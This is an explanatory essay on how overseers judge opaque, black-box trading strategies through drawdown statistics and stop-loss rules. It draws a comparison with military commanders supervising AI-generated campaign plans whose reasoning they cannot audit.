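# Overseeing black-box trading strategies, and what it teaches about opaque military plans

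## Black-box trading strategies, their overseers, and the comparison with war

A quantitative trading strategy is a set of rules, written as computer code, for buying and selling shares, bonds, futures and other financial instruments. Many hedge funds, private investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients, run their money this way. The people responsible for the money often cannot understand the rules. An *overseer* is anyone who has the authority to stop a strategy but did not write it. A strategy is a *black-box strategy* when its overseer can see its positions and results but cannot see, or cannot understand, the reasons for its trades. Overseeing one is difficult because sound strategies lose money fairly often, and a run of losses looks much the same from outside whether the strategy is sound or broken.

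Military commanders may come to face a similar decision. An *opaque plan* is a military plan whose reasoning the responsible commanders cannot follow or audit. A commander who adopts one becomes its overseer and has to judge whether to continue it while it is running, perhaps badly.

### From signal to profit and loss

A hypothetical fund has $100 million of capital and a strategy that trades crude oil futures. Every evening, the strategy's program takes in prices, inventories, weather and other data and computes a signal, such as a forecast that oil is slightly more likely to rise than fall the next day. To turn the signal into a position, the program weighs the strength of the forecast against oil's volatility, trading costs and the fund's exposure limits, and sets a target holding of $10 million. The fund already holds $6 million, so the program sends orders for another $4 million, usually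 in small pieces to avoid pushing up the price.

The next day oil rises by 0.5 percent. The fund *marks to market*, meaning it values its positions at current prices, usually daily, and books a gain of $50,000 less trading costs. The cycle then repeats, and a real fund runs it across dozens or hundreds of markets. One day's result carries almost no information, because the forecasts are right only slightly more often than they are wrong and the profit comes from repetition.

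Funds often hold positions worth more than the money their investors put in. *Leverage* is the ratio of a fund's positions to its investors' capital. At a leverage of three, a 1 percent fall in everything the fund owns costs its investors 3 percent of their capital. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had much higher leverage.

Overseers judge a strategy's record by a few standard measures. Suppose that $100 in the fund on 1 January grows to $120 by the end of April, falls to $102 by the end of July and recovers to $112 by the end of December. *Drawdown* is the fall in a strategy's value from its highest point so far. It is 18/120, or 15 percent, at the end of July and about 7 percent at the end of the year. *Time under water* is how long the strategy has stayed below its previous high, which is eight months at the end of December and still increasing.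 The *Sharpe ratio* is the yearly return above the risk-free rate (roughly what government bills pay) divided by the yearly volatility of returns. With a return of 12 percent, a risk-free rate of 4 percent and volatility of 16 percent, it is 8/16, or 0.5. All of these measures describe only past results, so a strategy with excellent figures can still have high *tail risk*, the chance of a rare, very large loss that an ordinary record does not show.

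### Secret strategies and inexplicable ones

Some trading strategies are opaque because their owners keep them secret. The standard example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, the fund returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, without one losing year. The figures became public in a 2019 book, and the finance professor who then tried to explain them had never seen anything like them in a career of reading studies of investment performance. In 2017 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises American futures markets, wanted to review Renaissance's trading software, but the firm declined because it feared a leak, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Eyes Renaissance Code*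 (2017), which relays a newspaper report. Renaissance could still choose to give outsiders access, and they could then ask the researchers who wrote the code about it.

With other strategies, nobody can explain the trades. Ledford (2017), in *The rise of machine learning*, describes machine learning as a family of algorithms that find repeatable patterns in data without instructions about which patterns to look for. Ledford was chief scientist of Man AHL, the computer-driven arm of the London hedge fund company Man Group. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), Man AHL's engineers built a system around 2012 that did well in simulations, but they could not explain why it made its trades. Handing over the code would not have explained them, because such a system's trades depend on layers of numbers set during training. The practice has since spread to firms that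 used to doubt it. Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reported that machine learning was behind about a fifth of the trading signals in the main multi-strategy fund of AQR, a $128 billion manager known for classic rules-based investing.

A contract or a court order can end secrecy but does nothing about complexity, so Man Group needed another way to become comfortable with its black-box system. The firm normally moved promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks, but it held this one back until 2014. A portfolio manager, Nick Granger, then gave the system a small sum and added more after each profitable stage. Engineers capped its exposure, a person checked unusual trades before they went out, and a diagnostic tool helped reconstruct decisions afterwards. By 2015 the system contributed about half the profits of one of the firm's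 largest funds while controlling a small share of its assets. This account comes mostly from executives describing their own success. Bloomberg also notes that many such algorithms turn out to be duds and that an index of twelve AI-driven funds had failed to beat the American stock market since 2011.

In one episode from that account, in August 2015, the system profited from a falling market amid worries about China's economy. After American shares had dropped by about 3 percent, it began to buy, though nobody had programmed it to buy dips. That day turned out to be one of the algorithm's most successful. If the market had kept falling, the same purchases would have looked like a malfunction, and a risk manager watching at the time had no way to tell whether the system was malfunctioning or trading well.

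### Who can stop a strategy

The overseers of a trading strategy differ in what they see and what they can do. An investor, such as a pension fund, typically receives a monthly return and some summary of risk, and can withdraw its money, often only after a notice period. Investors also ask questions, and Man Group's chief executive hesitated at the thought of telling large clients who had just lost money that he could not say why. The risk manager works inside the firm, sees positions and profits daily or faster, and can lower the strategy's limits so that it has to hold less. Exchanges and regulators can halt trading. They can see orders and trades from many firms at once, which investors and risk managers cannot, but they know the least about what any one strategy is meant to do.

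Many overseers set a *stop rule*, a threshold fixed in advance at which they cut or end their exposure. The most common kind is a drawdown limit. An investor in the imaginary fund above who had decided to leave at a drawdown of 15 percent would have sold at $102 in July and missed the recovery to $112. If the strategy was sound, selling was a *false alarm*. The opposite error, letting a broken strategy run, is a *missed failure*. Tightening the limit makes missed failures rarer but false alarms more common, and loosening it does the reverse.

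Some controls are designed for problems that develop quickly. A *kill switch* immediately cancels a system's orders and blocks new ones. A *circuit breaker* is a pause that a trading venue imposes on all participants when prices move too far. Stopping is useful only if it leads to a *safe state*, in which the stopped system does no further harm. A fund with no positions is in a safe state, but a kill switch alone does not put a fund in that state, because the fund's existing positions keep gaining and losing value.

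### The commander's problem

Suppose a planning system gives a commander a plan for a campaign of several weeks, and the plan beats the staff's own in simulation, but no one on the staff can say why it puts the main effort where it does. The commander may well hesitate to adopt it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Thom Hawkins, a project officer for AI with the US Army, reports a soldier's prediction that recommending a course of action "because the computer said so" would earn him a punch in the face. Hawkins writes that the commander cannot confirm that the machine understood the mission's goals, or that anyone has uncovered and written down its assumptions.

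The second of these gaps does the most damage once the operation has begun. A conventional staff plan lists its assumptions (the bridges will hold, the enemy reserve will stay in the north), so the commander knows the plan is in trouble when one of them fails. An opaque plan may depend just as heavily on assumptions it doesn't list. If the advance slows in the second week, the commander, like the investor in July, sees results below expectation and cannot tell from the plan itself whether its logic allowed for them.

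None of the accounts cited here of the US military's AI tools describes a machine that composes a whole campaign plan. The Pentagon's AI command-and-control platform in late 2026 was the Maven Smart System, for which Palantir integrates the software. Public knowledge of it comes largely from officials' statements in the defence press. More than 100,000 personnel used it by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and the department's AI chief credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) also reports officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran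 within 96 hours, which is targeting rather than campaign planning. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists functions closer to planning: weighing response options, tracking outcomes and, more recently, force disposition, modelling and simulation. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks of the Iran operation and kept about half of them in use, according to its data chief. Those figures come second-hand from The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), and nobody has independently verified them.

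### Fast machines and slow decisions

Two comparisons between markets and war are easily confused. One is between fast automated trading and fast autonomous weapons. In both, programs react to one another in fractions of a second, and a fault spreads before any human can step in. This similarity is the basis of the "flash war" argument that opposing weapons could escalate a conflict by themselves, much as trading programs have crashed markets. Because the danger is speed, the remedies have to be automatic too.

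The other comparison, between a slow opaque strategy and a campaign plan, is the one that applies to a commander with an opaque plan. "Slow" here describes the overseer's decision, however fast the trades are. According to expert testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, published by the Tax Policy Center, the Renaissance funds made more than 100,000 trades a day, yet an investor in such a fund decides over months whether to stay. A commander some weeks into a campaign also has time to read reports and confer. Neither has a way to tell what the results mean, and a quicker switch would not provide one.

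### Do military users need an explanation?

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross have both named explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they expect too much of it. Explanations help the engineers who design a system or look for its faults, but the people who deploy it most need to predict what it will do.

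Wood's reasons are largely practical. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations, and a list of reasons drawn up beforehand will be either too long to use or too short to cover the situations the weapon encounters. When a human does supervise, combat leaves little time to read explanations, and a plausible one can mislead. Wood cites an image classifier that highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute. His model of a good arrangement is the combat dog and its handler. Nobody can see into the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it for years knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave, and predicts its behavior better than an animal psychologist with a superior theory of dogs. Wood fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a box to tick and then neglect this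 kind of familiarity.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), writing from inside the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, take the opposite view in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. They hold that defence organisations need a clear understanding of how their systems work internally. They give an example from their own research on mission planning, where one common technique assumes that small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the outcome. In war that is often false. This is a problem for Wood's view, because knowing the assumption warns a user where the system's good behaviour ends, which knowing only its good record so far does not. They propose that companies keep their systems closed to the general market but open them to audit by trusted government partners under contract. That would deal with secrecy but do much less about complexity, and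 Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that modern systems are becoming harder to understand and verify.

Nicholas Carroll, writing in February 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, argues that commanders must justify their decisions to superiors, political leaders and the public, and cannot justify what they cannot explain. Wood's example of the dog handler is a fair answer, since it is reasonable to hold the handler responsible although nobody can read the dog's mind. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, doubts that human decisions are any more open than a machine's. In one experiment she cites, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, and then explained that they liked the box or that their mother used it. Kovite concludes that a machine able to explain itself might be more transparent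 than a soldier. The finding is a useful corrective, but it concerns snap choices. A staff plan is a written argument, and other officers can check its assumptions whatever the writers' real reasons were.

Wood's case is strongest for weapons, which do similar things many times. The handler's knowledge comes from long training with the same dog, and Man Group's confidence came from years of tests followed by gradually larger stakes. A campaign plan runs only once, so familiarity with the planning system would have to come from exercises or its earlier plans, neither of which tests this plan against this enemy. The case for demanding an explanation is therefore stronger for plans than for weapons, even if a full explanation is out of reach. Hawkins suggests the more modest step of letting the staff question the plan and rework it with the machine. If the machine's answers include what should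 have happened by the tenth day, the commander can compare them with that day's reports, whether or not the answers faithfully describe how the machine arrived at the plan.

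## What a run of losses proves: the mathematics of drawdown limits

A commander who wants to check an opaque plan against the tenth day's reports first needs a forecast for that day from the machine. The overseer of a trading strategy can calculate a forecast without help from the machine. From the return and volatility they expect, overseers can work out how much the strategy could lose, and for how long, even if nothing is wrong. These losses can be larger and last longer than most people expect. At ordinary Sharpe ratios, an overseer who sees only results may need years to tell a sound strategy from a broken one.

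### The triple penance rule

The standard model treats a strategy's result as a steady drift plus random noise. The drift, μ, is the expected yearly return above the risk-free rate. The noise has yearly volatility σ, and the Sharpe ratio (SR) is μ/σ. After t years the expected gain is μt, but the noise grows only as σ√t because good and bad days partly cancel. The model assumes each day's noise is independent of the day before, which makes the strategy's value a *random walk* with an upward drift.

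How bad might the result be at time t if the strategy is sound? The overseer picks a level of bad luck, for instance the worst 5 percent of outcomes, which begins z = 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The boundary of the worst 5 percent is then

Q(t) = μt − zσ√t

Early on, the square root outweighs the drift and the boundary falls. Later the drift wins and the boundary rises again. It is lowest where its slope, μ − zσ/(2√t), equals zero, which happens at the time

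T = (zσ/2μ)²

At that moment the noise term is twice the expected gain, and the loss is z²σ²/4μ. The boundary returns to zero when μt = zσ√t, which happens at t = (zσ/μ)², or 4T. A sound but unlucky strategy therefore loses money for a period T and needs another 3T to recover. Bailey and López de Prado named this the triple penance rule in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*. The open-source code in *A set of functions for Triple Penance Rule* uses these formulas to compute the maximum loss and both times.

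With a volatility of 10 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 1, the boundary reaches its lowest point, a loss of 6.8 percent, after 0.68 years and returns to zero after 2.7 years. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it reaches a low of 13.5 percent after 2.7 years and returns to zero after 10.8 years. Halving the Sharpe ratio thus doubles the loss and quadruples both times. A pension fund that holds a good strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 for a decade still has about a one in twenty chance of earning no more than the risk-free rate.

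Real returns are often not independent. In many hedge fund records, a bad month makes another bad month somewhat more likely, which is called *serial correlation*. Bailey and López de Prado estimate that ignoring it understates the possible losses of hedge fund strategies by as much as 70 percent, and that some funds may dismiss more than three times as many skilled managers as they consider acceptable. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, reports in its account of the working paper that correcting for serial correlation in hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013 cut the ratio of recovery time to the length of the slide from 3 to as little as 1.6. CAIA takes this as a sign that good managers may recover in a tolerable time, but a smaller ratio doesn't by itself mean a quicker recovery, because persistent losses also make the slide longer.

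### Losses measured from the peak

The boundary Q(t) applies to gains and losses measured from a fixed starting date, whereas a drawdown is measured from the peak. At the end of July, the previous section's imaginary fund was 15 percent below its April peak but still 2 percent above its January value. Part of that peak was luck, and measuring from the luckiest date in the record counts the loss of that luck against the strategy.

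Under the same model, once a sound strategy has run for many years, the chance that it is at least d below its peak on any given date is e^(−2μd/σ²). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives d = 1.5σ/SR. At a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10 percent, that is a drawdown of 15 percent, more than twice the 6.8 percent of the first calculation. The imaginary fund, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a volatility of 16 percent, would be at least 15 percent below its peak more than a third of the time, so the drawdown that led the investor to sell in July was ordinary.

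In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated the exact probabilities of drawdowns of different depths and durations in a record of limited length. For a ten-year record, they found that the current drawdown has a 5 percent chance of being deeper than about 1.5/SR, in units of yearly volatility, and a 5 percent chance of having lasted longer than about 2.14/SR² years. The second formula overshoots at low Sharpe ratios, since no drawdown can outlast the record. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 it gives 8.6 years, while the exact calculation gives seven. Rej and colleagues believe that managers and investors underestimate how long and deep a normal drawdown can be. All three worked at Capital Fund Management, a Paris firm that runs strategies of this kind and has an interest in that message because it earns fees from patient clients, but anyone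 can check the mathematics.

These limits apply to a single look at the record on a date chosen in advance. An overseer who checks every day and stops at the first breach will raise far more false alarms. Under the same model, the average wait until a sound strategy first falls d below its peak is

(e^k − 1 − k) / (2SR²) years, where k = 2SR × d/σ

A sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10 percent would breach a drawdown limit of 6.8 percent, and be dropped, after nine months on average. With a limit of 15 percent the average wait is eight years, so the strategy is still more likely than not to breach it within ten. *Drawdown* (Goldberg and Mahmoud, 2016) describes the same effect in simulations, where a longer record shifts the whole distribution of maximum drawdowns towards larger losses. The paper adds that more frequent data also tend to give larger drawdowns, since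 daily closing values do not show a crash that reverses within the day. A drawdown limit therefore means little without a stated period and frequency of measurement.

### Three explanations for a breach

Rej and colleagues offer three explanations for a drawdown that crosses its 5 percent limit. The strategy may be as good as believed but unlucky, the manager may have overestimated its Sharpe ratio, or the model of drift plus noise may be wrong. Their test cannot separate bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio. It can only show how far the estimate would have to fall for the drawdown to be unremarkable. If a strategy with a supposed Sharpe ratio of 1 and an annual volatility of 10 percent is 20 percent below its peak, the drawdown is twice its annual volatility, and the Sharpe ratio that puts it exactly on the 5 percent line is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A strategy with that ratio would still be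 respectable, so this is a much milder conclusion than that the strategy is broken.

The model is wrong if returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution allows, if volatility changes or if losses persist, and each of these makes drawdowns deeper or longer than the formulas predict. *Stop the Losses!* (Jeon and Masturzo, 2025) cites an index of funds that seek *alternative risk premia*, which are returns from well-studied patterns across many markets. The index fell by more than 10 percent in March 2020, after a year in which its volatility had been only 4.4 percent. That fall was about eight times an ordinary month's movement, too large to be bad luck under the model, whatever the Sharpe ratio.

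A drawdown's depth and length together can help identify a case like this. Rej and colleagues calculate that for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, a drawdown at the 5 percent limit, about 0.95 of yearly volatility, is very unlikely to be less than two months old. Random noise normally takes time to produce a loss that large. When a strategy loses that much in a week, the overseer has reason to suspect that conditions have changed or that the risk figures were wrong, and should look at the positions rather than wait for more returns. Rej and colleagues still favour the simple model as a benchmark because it errs on the side of caution. It is cautious only in that it leads to early warnings, and it also makes the strategy look safer in advance than it is.

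### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

An overseer may not know whether the strategy has any edge at all. Without one, μ is zero and the result after t years is pure noise, which exceeds zσ√t only one time in twenty. With an edge, the expected gain is μt, and it reaches that level after

t = (z/SR)² years

An unlucky sound strategy gets back to zero at 4T, which is also when an average sound strategy's results can first be distinguished from luck. This takes about seven trading days at a Sharpe ratio of 10 and nearly eleven years at 0.5.

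Even those waits are too short for a reliable judgment. After (z/SR)² years, the average sound strategy has only just reached the threshold, so an overseer who dropped every strategy below it would stop 95 percent of broken strategies but also half of the sound ones. Cutting those false alarms to 5 percent, while still catching 95 percent of broken strategies, takes four times as long, which is about 27 trading days at a Sharpe ratio of 10 and 43 years at 0.5.

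The table gathers the figures for a volatility of 10 percent. The drawdown limits are for a ten-year record.

| Sharpe ratio | Lowest point of the 5% boundary, from the start | Boundary back at zero; skill stands out from luck | 5% limit on depth, from the peak | 5% limit on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13.5% after 2.7 years | 10.8 years | about 29% | about 7 years |
| 1 | −6.8% after 8 months | 2.7 years | 15% | 2.1 years |
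| 2 | −3.4% after 2 months | 8 months | 7.5% | 6 months |
| 10 | −0.7% after 2 trading days | 7 trading days | 1.5% | 5 trading days |

The Sharpe ratio depends on how good each forecast is and how many forecasts the strategy makes. Suppose each bet wins or loses the same amount and the forecast is right 51 percent of the time. The average gain per bet is then 0.02 of the stake, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. Over N independent bets a year, the expected total gain grows with N and its standard deviation with √N, so the yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.02√N. Telling this skill from luck takes (1.645/0.02)², or about 6,800, bets. A strategy that makes one bet each trading day has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3 and would need 27 years to make that many, while one that makes a thousand a day with the same accuracy has a Sharpe ratio of 10 and would need about a week.

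Frequent trading shortens the test only to the extent that the bets are independent. If the thousand daily bets have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, they carry as much information as about 91 independent ones, by the usual formula N/(1 + (N − 1) × correlation). The week needed to prove the strategy becomes about three and a half months. The more than 100,000 daily trades of the Renaissance funds probably also amount to far fewer separate bets, since a fund breaks one position into many small orders. Strategies that make few bets need much better forecasts. Even one that is right 60 percent of the time needs 65 independent bets to prove itself, which takes more than five years at twelve bets a year. A military campaign plan produces only a handful of results, and each depends on the ones before.

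The problem is harder when a strategy used to work and may have stopped. Overseers then have to judge it on its results since any break, but nobody knows when that break occurred. The last peak is a natural guess, which is a sensible reason to watch drawdowns despite their many false alarms. Even a long and excellent record before the peak is almost no help in judging whether the strategy still earns what it once did.

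### What stopping costs

Whether to stop a strategy is a separate question from whether it is sound, because stopping a sound strategy forgoes its future profits. In *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, Kaminski and Lo (2014) measure how a stop-loss rule changes expected return. Their rule moves all the money from a strategy into a safe asset once the loss over some recent window passes a threshold, and moves it back after the strategy has a good enough day, week or month. The *stopping premium* is the expected return with the rule minus the expected return without it.

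The two returns differ only while the money is out of the strategy. With returns measured above the risk-free rate, the premium is therefore −p × m, where p is the share of time spent out and m is the strategy's average return during that time. A stop rule raises the return only if m is negative, which means the strategy must do worse than cash after the rule triggers. Losses before the trigger are not in the formula.

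In a random walk, past returns don't help predict future ones, so m equals μ. The premium is then −pμ, which is negative for any strategy with a positive expected return. If a strategy has an expected return of 5 percent a year, a rule that keeps an investor out of it for a fifth of the time lowers the investor's expected return by 1 percentage point a year. The rule will usually also lower volatility, but so would holding less of the strategy from the start.

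The result assumes that the investor knows μ. *Trading to Stops* (Imkeller and Rogers, 2014) examines this assumption by modelling a risk-averse investor who repeatedly buys into a fund and leaves at a fixed gain or a fixed loss. When the investor knew the fund's drift, it was usually best to have no lower stop. When the investor considered a range of possible drifts, stops became worthwhile as protection against having the wrong model. The overseer of a black-box strategy never knows μ, so a loss does carry information about the future, because it lowers the estimate of μ.

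Stops can also raise returns when losses persist. Kaminski and Lo consider returns in which a fraction ρ of any surprise carries over to the next period. For reasonable settings of the rule, the premium is then at least about p(ρσ − μ), so it cannot be negative if ρ is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio. Both must be measured over the same period. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.29 monthly (dividing by √12) and 0.06 daily. A monthly carry-over of 29 percent would be high for any strategy. If returns tend to reverse, ρ is negative and the stop sells just before the recovery.

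Kaminski and Lo's remaining case is the closest to a strategy that may have broken. Returns switch between a good regime with average return μ₁ and a bad one with average return μ₂, again measured relative to the risk-free rate, and are random within each. A stop rule breaks even if the bad regime makes up μ₁/(μ₁ − μ₂) of the time the rule keeps the investor out. For American share-index futures, they estimated yearly returns of 22.3 percent in the good regime and −39.0 percent in the bad one. Futures returns are already roughly net of the risk-free rate, so the required share is about 36 percent. The overall return of 7.3 percent implies that the bad regime lasted about a quarter of the time. Random exits would have fallen in it about that often, so a rule only somewhat better than random would have broken even.

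If a strategy has merely lost its edge, its μ₂ is zero and the same formula puts the required share at 100 percent, so a single false alarm makes the rule do worse than never stopping. Such a strategy earns on average what cash earns, so leaving it gains no expected return. The investor does save fees and trading costs, avoids unrewarded risk, and can put the money into something better. These are the main reasons to stop a strategy that has faded, and they seldom require hurry.

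### Tests on market records

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on the same share-index futures, using daily prices from January 1993 to November 2011 and ten-year US Treasury note futures as the asset to switch into. They varied the window for counting losses from three trading days to more than two years, and the threshold from half a standard deviation to one and a half. The stopping premium was negative over a wide range of settings with short windows, but could be positive at monthly and longer intervals. In one version the rule raised the return by 1.5 percent, cut volatility by 5 percent and raised the Sharpe ratio by as much as 20 percent.

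That result should be treated with caution. Share prices fell for many months on end in 2000–2002 and again in 2007–2009, which is ideal for a slow stop rule, and the best of many settings, chosen in hindsight, looks better than anyone could have expected beforehand. Kaminski and Lo also found that the market had alternated between stretches of persistence and stretches of reversal, so anyone using a stop rule is betting that the next decline will persist.

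Varma, in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, is much more hostile to such limits. He runs an investment firm and is summarising his own study, which appeared in the *Journal of Portfolio Management* in November 2025 and used nearly three decades of data on dozens of exchange-traded funds. Rules that sold after a fixed drawdown rarely helped, and they typically failed through repeated exits. An investor who sells after a 10 percent fall, misses the recovery, buys back and sells again 11 percent down has lost about 20 percent, while someone who held on through both declines may have lost nothing. Varma thinks traders trust these rules because they learn on the American S&P 500 index, where severe drawdowns have been up to seven times as frequent as a normal distribution predicts. A fund of British shares showed no such pattern, and a Japanese one looked somewhat similar to the S&P 500, but the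 rules did not improve results even where the pattern was present.

Varma also tested pairs trades, in which an investor buys one fund and sells another short. Drawdown rules seemed to improve these trades over the full history, but the benefit came from limiting losses on pairs that had no reason to make money at the time. Most of it disappeared when he looked only at periods when the idea behind each pair was relevant. He calls the apparent improvement an illusion, which is right for his purpose, since a trader who knows that a trade has no basis should not be in it. But the overseer of a black-box strategy doesn't know which trades have a basis, and so wants a rule that limits losses on those without one.

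Jeon and Masturzo, of the American investment firm Research Affiliates, come closer to the problem of overseeing computer-driven strategies. They first simulated 900 strategies, each over 25 years, and confirmed that stops helped when ρ was above the Sharpe ratio, hurt when it was below, and made no difference when the two were equal. They then built a strategy from twelve components, such as one that buys cheap bonds and sells expensive ones, and ran it on 25 years of market data with trading costs and a one-day delay. Each component had its own stop, much as large hedge funds give each manager a loss budget. No setting raised the return or the Sharpe ratio. With the tightest stops and full exits, trading costs pushed the Sharpe ratio from 0.93 to below zero.

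Jeon and Masturzo still favour stops. Every setting made extreme losses rarer or smaller relative to gains, and the looser ones reduced the maximum drawdown at little cost. The stops would have helped in March 2020. On a second strategy, which followed price trends in 71 markets, the effect on drawdowns was less reliable, and in April 2025 the stops brought no net gain because they missed the rebound after the American tariff announcement. Jeon and Masturzo recommend modest stops mainly because managers under stress tend to override their own systems at bad moments, and a rule agreed in advance may prevent that. Their backtest cannot measure this benefit because it does not include managers overriding the system.

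ACFR's *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, an overview from a finance research centre in Auckland, also finds that the width of the stop matters. It reports that tight stops are hurt by frequent trading, much of it during market declines, when trading costs more. Stops at 10 to 20 percent still reduced the risk of large losses after costs.

There is also evidence that overseers can learn something about a fund's managers from its drawdowns. Yan and Riley found in *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows* (2022) that mutual funds with large drawdowns tended to have them again. Among funds with strong past returns, those with small past drawdowns went on to beat their benchmarks by an average of 2.4 percent a year. Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, several of them at Man Group, argue in *Drawdowns* (2020) that drawdown rules are particularly useful for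 spotting managers who have lost their ability because of new competition, staff departures or too much money to invest.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Varma, like Kaminski and Lo, applied stops to markets, which tend to recover and have no skill that could fade. Jeon and Masturzo tested strategies that they already knew had worked over the whole period. In both cases, a stop had little chance to do what Van Hemert and colleagues want it to do, which is to catch a strategy that has permanently stopped working. The tests do show what a stop costs when nothing has broken, and that it costs least when the limit is wide and trading is cheap.

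### Cutting exposure gradually

An overseer can also reduce a position step by step, which makes a false alarm less expensive. CXO Advisory, a digest of investment research, gives the example of a rule that halves the investment at a set drawdown and restores it once the strategy has regained half the loss. In Jeon and Masturzo's test of the twelve-part strategy, cutting components by half at the wider thresholds reduced performance very little.

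Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, takes the idea to its limit with a rule that adjusts the position continuously and guarantees that the drawdown never exceeds a chosen maximum. Call the present drawdown d and the maximum d_max. The share of the account that the investor can still afford to lose is

M = (d_max − d)/(1 − d)

Because d and d_max are fractions of the peak, the formula divides by 1 − d to give a fraction of what remains. If the position can lose at most a fraction L of its value in one period, and interest is negligible, the position may be at most M/L of the account. Hsieh proves that an investor who stays within this bound in every period cannot breach the drawdown limit, and that one who exceeds it can.

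If an account with a maximum drawdown of 20 percent has fallen from its peak of $100 to $88, it can lose another $8 before reaching its floor of $80. M is therefore 0.08/0.88, or about 9.1 percent of the account. If the strategy can lose at most 25 percent of its position in a day, the position can be up to 0.091/0.25 of the account, which is about 36 percent, or $32. The worst one-day loss is then $8, which would leave the account at exactly $80. The same rule allows a position of $80 at the peak, $16 at a drawdown of 16 percent, and $4 at 19 percent.

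With only $4 invested, even an excellent strategy cannot recover the losses, so gradual reduction becomes, in effect, an ordinary stop near the limit. Hsieh tested the rule with a 10 percent limit on a fund of global shares from January 2020, just before the pandemic crash, to September 2022. Holding the fund throughout returned 10.6 percent, with a maximum drawdown of 34 percent. The rule kept the drawdown to 10 percent but missed the recovery and lost 8.4 percent overall. Hsieh therefore added a restart, which sets the measured drawdown back to zero when the limit is near and resumes trading at a smaller size. This version gained 21 percent, again with a maximum drawdown of 10 percent.

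Restarting works well when the market recovers quickly from a crash, as it did in 2020. In a long decline, each restart would allow another loss, and two successive losses of 10 percent reduce an account by 19 percent. Restarting therefore gives up the guarantee the rule was meant to provide, in exchange for a chance of recovery. An overseer has to choose between the guarantee and that chance, and cannot tell from the returns so far which is right.

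Even without restarts, the guarantee holds only if no loss exceeds L, the figure assumed for the worst loss. If the strategy in the example loses 40 percent in a day instead of 25, the $32 position loses $12.80, and the account falls below its floor to $75.20. Because of tail risk, the strategy's record is a poor source for the overseer's estimate of L.

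## What a good record can hide, and how known limits change behaviour

An overseer who assumes a strategy can't lose more than its worst past loss may be badly wrong, even after eight excellent years. To demonstrate this in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated what it would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

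### A fund that sells crash insurance

The invented fund earned an average of 3.7 percent a month, against 1.4 percent for the S&P 500. It lost money in only 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index. By the formula in the previous section, a strategy with that ratio can be distinguished from luck in less than nine months.

The fund's method requires no skill at forecasting. Every month it sold put options on the S&P 500. A put option lets its buyer sell at a set price, the *strike*, until a set date, so it works as insurance against a falling market. The fund's options had strikes about 7 percent below the index and ran for at most three months. Usually the index stayed above the strike and the fund kept the premium.

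The fund's worst months were August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3 and 16.2 percent, a combined drawdown of almost a third. It then gained 27.0 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November, passed its old peak and finished the year up 87.3 percent. An investor with a 30 percent drawdown limit would have sold at the bottom, while one who stayed would probably have concluded that the fund could survive a crisis.

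Lo lists the fund's positions for 1992, and they show that it could not have survived a 20 percent fall in the index. On 17 January the index stood at 419 and the fund had capital of $10.8 million. It had sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 and 1,950 with a strike of 390, each covering 100 units of the index. If the index had fallen by 20 percent, to 335, the fund would have owed 25 × 100 × 2,300, or $5.75 million, on the 360 puts and 55 × 100 × 1,950, or $10.7 million, on the 390 puts. The total, about $16.5 million, is roughly one and a half times its capital. A fall of 17 percent would have been enough to wipe out the fund. Its record begins in 1992, so it does not include the day in October 1987 when American shares fell by about 20 percent.

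Waiting for a longer record is no solution. Lo calculates that estimating the yearly probability of a rare event to within 2 percentage points, when the true figure is 5 percent, takes 475 years of data. An eight-year record has a 66 percent chance of containing no such event.

A list of positions would have been enough to reveal the danger in this case, but not in the case of Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II. That fund buys shares with borrowed money, buys more as the price falls and sells as it rises. This produces the same pattern of gains and losses as selling a put, although the fund sells no options. When the price of one of its 500 stocks dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. To an investor reading the weekly reports, this looks like a manager buying shares at a bargain price. The purchases that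 Man AHL's system made in the falling market of August 2015 would have looked much the same.

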